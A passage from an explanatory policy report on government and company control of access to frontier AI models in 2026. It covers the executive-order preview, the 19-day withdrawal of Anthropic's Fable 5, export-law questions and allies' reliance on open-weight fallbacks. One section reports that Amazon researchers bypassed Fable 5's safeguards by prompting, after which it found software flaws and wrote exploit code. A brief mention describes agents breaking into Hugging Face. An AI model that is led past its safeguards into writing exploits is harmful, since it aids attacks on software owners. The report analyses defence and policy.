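A secret test is harder to train for, which is an advantage when many public benchmarks have leaked. But developers can't know in advance where the threshold lies unless officials tell them, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats competitors equally. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the public criteria of the EU's AI Act. The test also covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model qualify.

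Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from a lobbying firm, adds that some industry officials had wanted 14. The difference matters because rivals keep working during the preview. If open-weight models reach the new model's level after four to seven months, the time that only the government has access uses up part of the lead that companies could have spent on repairs:

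| Government-only access | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 11% | 7% |
| 30 days | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days | 74% | 42% |

Officials can use the time to test the safeguards or find flaws in important software. Under the same order, the government was to set up a clearinghouse to check reported flaws and coordinate repairs.

A preview also gives the government a lead of its own. The NSA, whose director decides which models qualify, spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. On 5 June, Trump separately directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409 leaves any limits on how agencies may use a previewed model to the framework that officials and developers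 design. Without a clear limit, an agency could use the 30 days to look for ways into foreign systems before their owners had access to a similar model.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warns that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had testing agreements with the government, and Google and Microsoft agreed in May to provide access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The order therefore standardizes what the largest companies were mostly doing already.

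### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

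The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the directive a misunderstanding and complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

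On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His second letter did not extend the exemption to Fable 5. Selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could therefore use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while the public was still waiting for Fable 5, the safer version.

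On the same day, OpenAI initially limited access to its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who those partners were. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, identifies the release as GPT-5.6. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step towards wider release.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

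Mythos 5 remained limited to certain American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. Because the licence requirement was no longer in force, the remaining limits depended on Anthropic's choice of customers and its cooperation with officials. By November, Anthropic was selling the successor, Mythos 5.2, to verified organisations.

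The withdrawal also affects the dispute over Kimi K3. Fable 5 was first released five weeks before Moonshot presented K3, but it was publicly available for only about 18 days of that time, so Moonshot had much less than five weeks to distil it.

### Was Fable 5 dangerous enough to withdraw?

Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report before issuing the directive.

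Anthropic says that when it gave the same tasks to other models, less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the test. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

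Withdrawing a model denies attackers only what it can do beyond the best alternative they can get. Anthropic found no such advantage for the flaws Amazon reported. The advantage could be large for writing complete browser exploits, since the strongest closed models often managed this on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 never did. A bypass that unlocked the ability to write those exploits would have been a much better reason to withdraw Fable.

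Anthropic has proposed a scoring system for future cases, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a bypass on four questions:

- How much ability does it add beyond the tools that people already have?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does someone need to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

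A score on these questions would give officials and companies a common basis for debating what the government should do, though it would not settle the debate. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are correct.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a transparent process set out in law. The company argues that withdrawing models over any narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every such bypass.

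### The legal basis for the directive

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considers this use of them new in several ways. The department treated the model itself as controlled technology, counted remote use as an export, and applied the rule to foreigners from every country. Its export bureau had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code or underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers did not think it already had that power.

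An earlier attempt to control models focused on their weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, if their training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Controls on weights are meant to prevent a transfer that nobody can undo, whereas the 2026 directive concerned a service that Anthropic could switch off.

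Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month, so the courts may never decide this. Until they or Congress do, other AI service providers can't be sure whether the department could impose similar controls on them.

### Models that never go on sale

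Rules triggered by a release can miss a model that its developer doesn't release. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development. But the 30-day preview is counted back from the date the developer plans to give the model to other partners, so the preview has no start date if the developer has no such plan.

The June directive also covered the company's foreign employees. Mayer Brown warns that a broad interpretation could require licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems. Even then, the licences would control who works with a model but not what those staff use it for.

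California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, directly addresses developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from that use, and send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't approve models in advance and relies heavily on developers' own accounts of what their models can do.

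Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a model is put on the market. The Act largely exempts research and testing before then. Developers of the most powerful models must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that they will reach it, so officials may hear about a model before its release. The notification rule doesn't give the Commission a general power to approve the developer's internal use of the model.

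In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two academics at the University of Surrey, argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how organisations run their models. The break-in at Hugging Face supports their argument, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. They also cite press comments that existing rules don't cover internal use at all. That is slightly exaggerated, because California's reporting duty covers some internal use, but sending a summary to an emergency office would not have stopped an attack that lasted two days.

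These laws do even less to control governments' own agents. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law regulates companies that develop models, not the federal agencies that use them. Trump's June memorandum directs American national security agencies to ensure that their AI systems are reliable, controllable and lawful, according to the Congressional Research Service. But those agencies answer to the president, and he or a successor can change the instructions.

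### Would China restrict its own models?

China's government has its own reasons to limit AI exports. In July 2026, a column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard described reports that the Chinese Ministry of Commerce had met technology companies to discuss restrictions, including export bans, on their best models. Officials had also told Moonshot to get approval before accepting foreign venture capital. Some legal scholars were working on a law that could limit frontier systems to domestic release or keep them from the public.

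These were discussions, and open releases had not ended by October, when people could still download Z.ai's GLM-5.3. But anyone who relies on Chinese open-weight models to escape American control depends on the Chinese government to keep allowing new ones.

The US government could also restrict Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter of 22 July in which the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, opposed broad limits on open-weight models. The association accepted stricter rules for government systems when a company controlled by a foreign adversary operates the model, but saw no reason to apply them when an American company runs downloaded weights on its own computers and nobody abroad has access. This distinction makes sense for protecting data, but a model can still contain harmful behaviour that its developer trained into it.

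### Do controls buy useful time?

OpenAI justifies vetted access by arguing that defenders have less and less time to prepare before attackers get similar tools. On this view, controls are useful even if they eventually fail.

Skeptics of enforcement can point to the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s. The US government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the methods spread through academic papers and open-source software. By 2000, the government had removed most of the restrictions. Open-weight models are similarly easy to copy once published.

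Woodward and Rogoyski reply that even controls that eventually fail could keep a country from getting access for months or years, and that it would suffer in the meantime. They use this point to show that allies have something to fear. It also supports the case for controls, because a hostile state with no other way to get the model would be delayed for just as long.

A hostile state can often get access another way, though. GTG-1002 rented Claude like an ordinary customer, and Chinese companies allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil it. A nationality rule that relies on what customers say about themselves would mostly stop honest foreigners. Proper identity checks would stop more attackers, but they would also end the easy sign-up that makes a model publicly available.

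The delay also has to lead to repairs, which has been a weak point for open-source software. The June withdrawal was a particularly poor way to gain time because it also took the models away from defenders. During those 19 days, companies could not use Fable 5 to prepare for similar models from other developers.

### Allies without a frontier developer

The June withdrawal showed countries that don't build frontier models that they can lose access without warning. The French president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Companies that used Fable through large cloud providers lost it at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers.

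Most of these countries can't solve the problem by training a frontier model themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of the United Kingdom, which has strong research and security institutions but no British-owned frontier laboratory. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

They propose that governments instead negotiate guaranteed access, with consultation before any restriction, published reasons for it, exceptions for allies and remedies when access fails. Important organisations should also have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and an open-weight model as a fallback. They should store the model's weights locally and regularly test whether they can switch to it.

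A guarantee would make careless withdrawals less likely, but it might not hold in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski's own comparison with satellite navigation shows why. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service. Even close allies in Europe did not want to rely entirely on an American promise, so they built their own system. China also built one, and Russia revived an old one. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

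Using a stored open-weight model doesn't depend on anyone's promise of access, but it does require computers to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a country tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to set up the computers to run such models for government and critical services, far less than competing at the frontier.

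Whether a fallback is good enough depends on the work. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation, so an ally could probably handle much of its routine defence with a similar model. The ally would be at a bigger disadvantage when searching well-defended software for unknown flaws.

Critics can reasonably argue that June was an exception, because access returned within three weeks and American companies earn a lot of money from foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They also cite reports that other developers have accepted government "approval rights" over customers for their most advanced models. In its 26 June announcement, however, OpenAI said only that it had limited the release at the government's request and had told officials about the partners' participation, which is weaker evidence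 than the phrase "approval rights" implies.

Their evidence also doesn't show that a short withdrawal harms national defence. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic weaknesses, as they acknowledge, and a country can fix those without a frontier model. The danger they describe would be much greater if a lockout lasted for months while frontier models improved quickly.

### Who gets access first?

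Restricted access tends to favour organisations that are already powerful. The US government gets the first preview under Executive Order 14409. Most of Project Glasswing's launch partners were very large companies, and independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red. A security software start-up may therefore have to compete with a company that has had a better model for months.

One practical reason to start with large companies is that their repairs also protect their customers. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers, though applying doesn't guarantee funding or access. These measures reduce the cost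 for small organisations but don't give them staff who can use the model.

Control over access can also serve political or commercial purposes. The Business Standard column notes that governments have often used security as a cover for protecting their industries. It adds that the June directive may have been partly an attempt to pressure Anthropic, which had tried to limit how the Pentagon used its models, but it offers no direct evidence of this. If the government published its criteria, outsiders could more easily test such suspicions by comparing how it treated similar models from different companies.

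*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes current access rules as fragmented and improvised by each AI company, with governments now trying to regain some control. RUSI wants a discussion of who should get access, how and when, followed by benchmarks and processes shared across the industry.

With shared rules, a company would at least not have to pass a different test for every developer. The rules would also need some flexibility, because criminals can use a published list of requirements to learn what to fake. Developers could publish the general criteria, the time limit for a decision and how to appeal, but keep their methods for detecting fraud private.

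None of these rules binds a developer in another country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most frontier development. Without one, a strict American rule delays American models but not Chinese ones. Even an agreement would do little about models already available for download or agents that either government builds in secret.

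### What each policy assumes about the gap

People who disagree about access often assume gaps of different sizes and lengths:

| Policy | Size of gap it assumes | How long the gap has to last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company vetting | Restricted models do much more, or refuse much less, than anything attackers can get | Until users have installed the repairs |
| Government preview | New models are well ahead of those already available | Clearly longer than 30 days |
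| Export licences | Models available abroad are much weaker | Several months or more |
| Guaranteed access for allies | Open-weight models are too weak for some important defensive work | At least as long as a possible lockout |
| Open-weight fallback | Open-weight models are good enough for essential work | No minimum, because the fallback works best when the gap is small |
| Shared criteria | Testers can measure the gap before a release | Long enough for testing, with each new model |

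The 30-day preview depends on the shortest lag between closed and open-weight models, and open-weight models usually lag by well over 30 days. However, the preview is useful only if officials learn something in time to act on it.

Company vetting needs a longer gap, especially for software whose users are slow to install repairs. Developers could therefore open a model to more people once the most important repairs are in place instead of after a fixed number of days.

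Licences that shut out whole countries depend on the most demanding assumption, that those countries cannot get a similar model elsewhere. They do little against a state that can download one, and they harm allies who obey the rules. They make more sense for a specific ability that no available model has, such as reliable exploit-writing in mid-2026. The Commerce Department would then have to review each licence as other models improved, because a useful restriction could become pointless within six months.

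A country can need both guaranteed access to a closed model and an open-weight fallback. Its government could use the open-weight model for routine defence and negotiate access to the closed one for harder work. The guarantee would matter less if open-weight models caught up. If closed models moved further ahead, the fallback would cover a smaller share of the work, and losing access to the closed model would do more damage.
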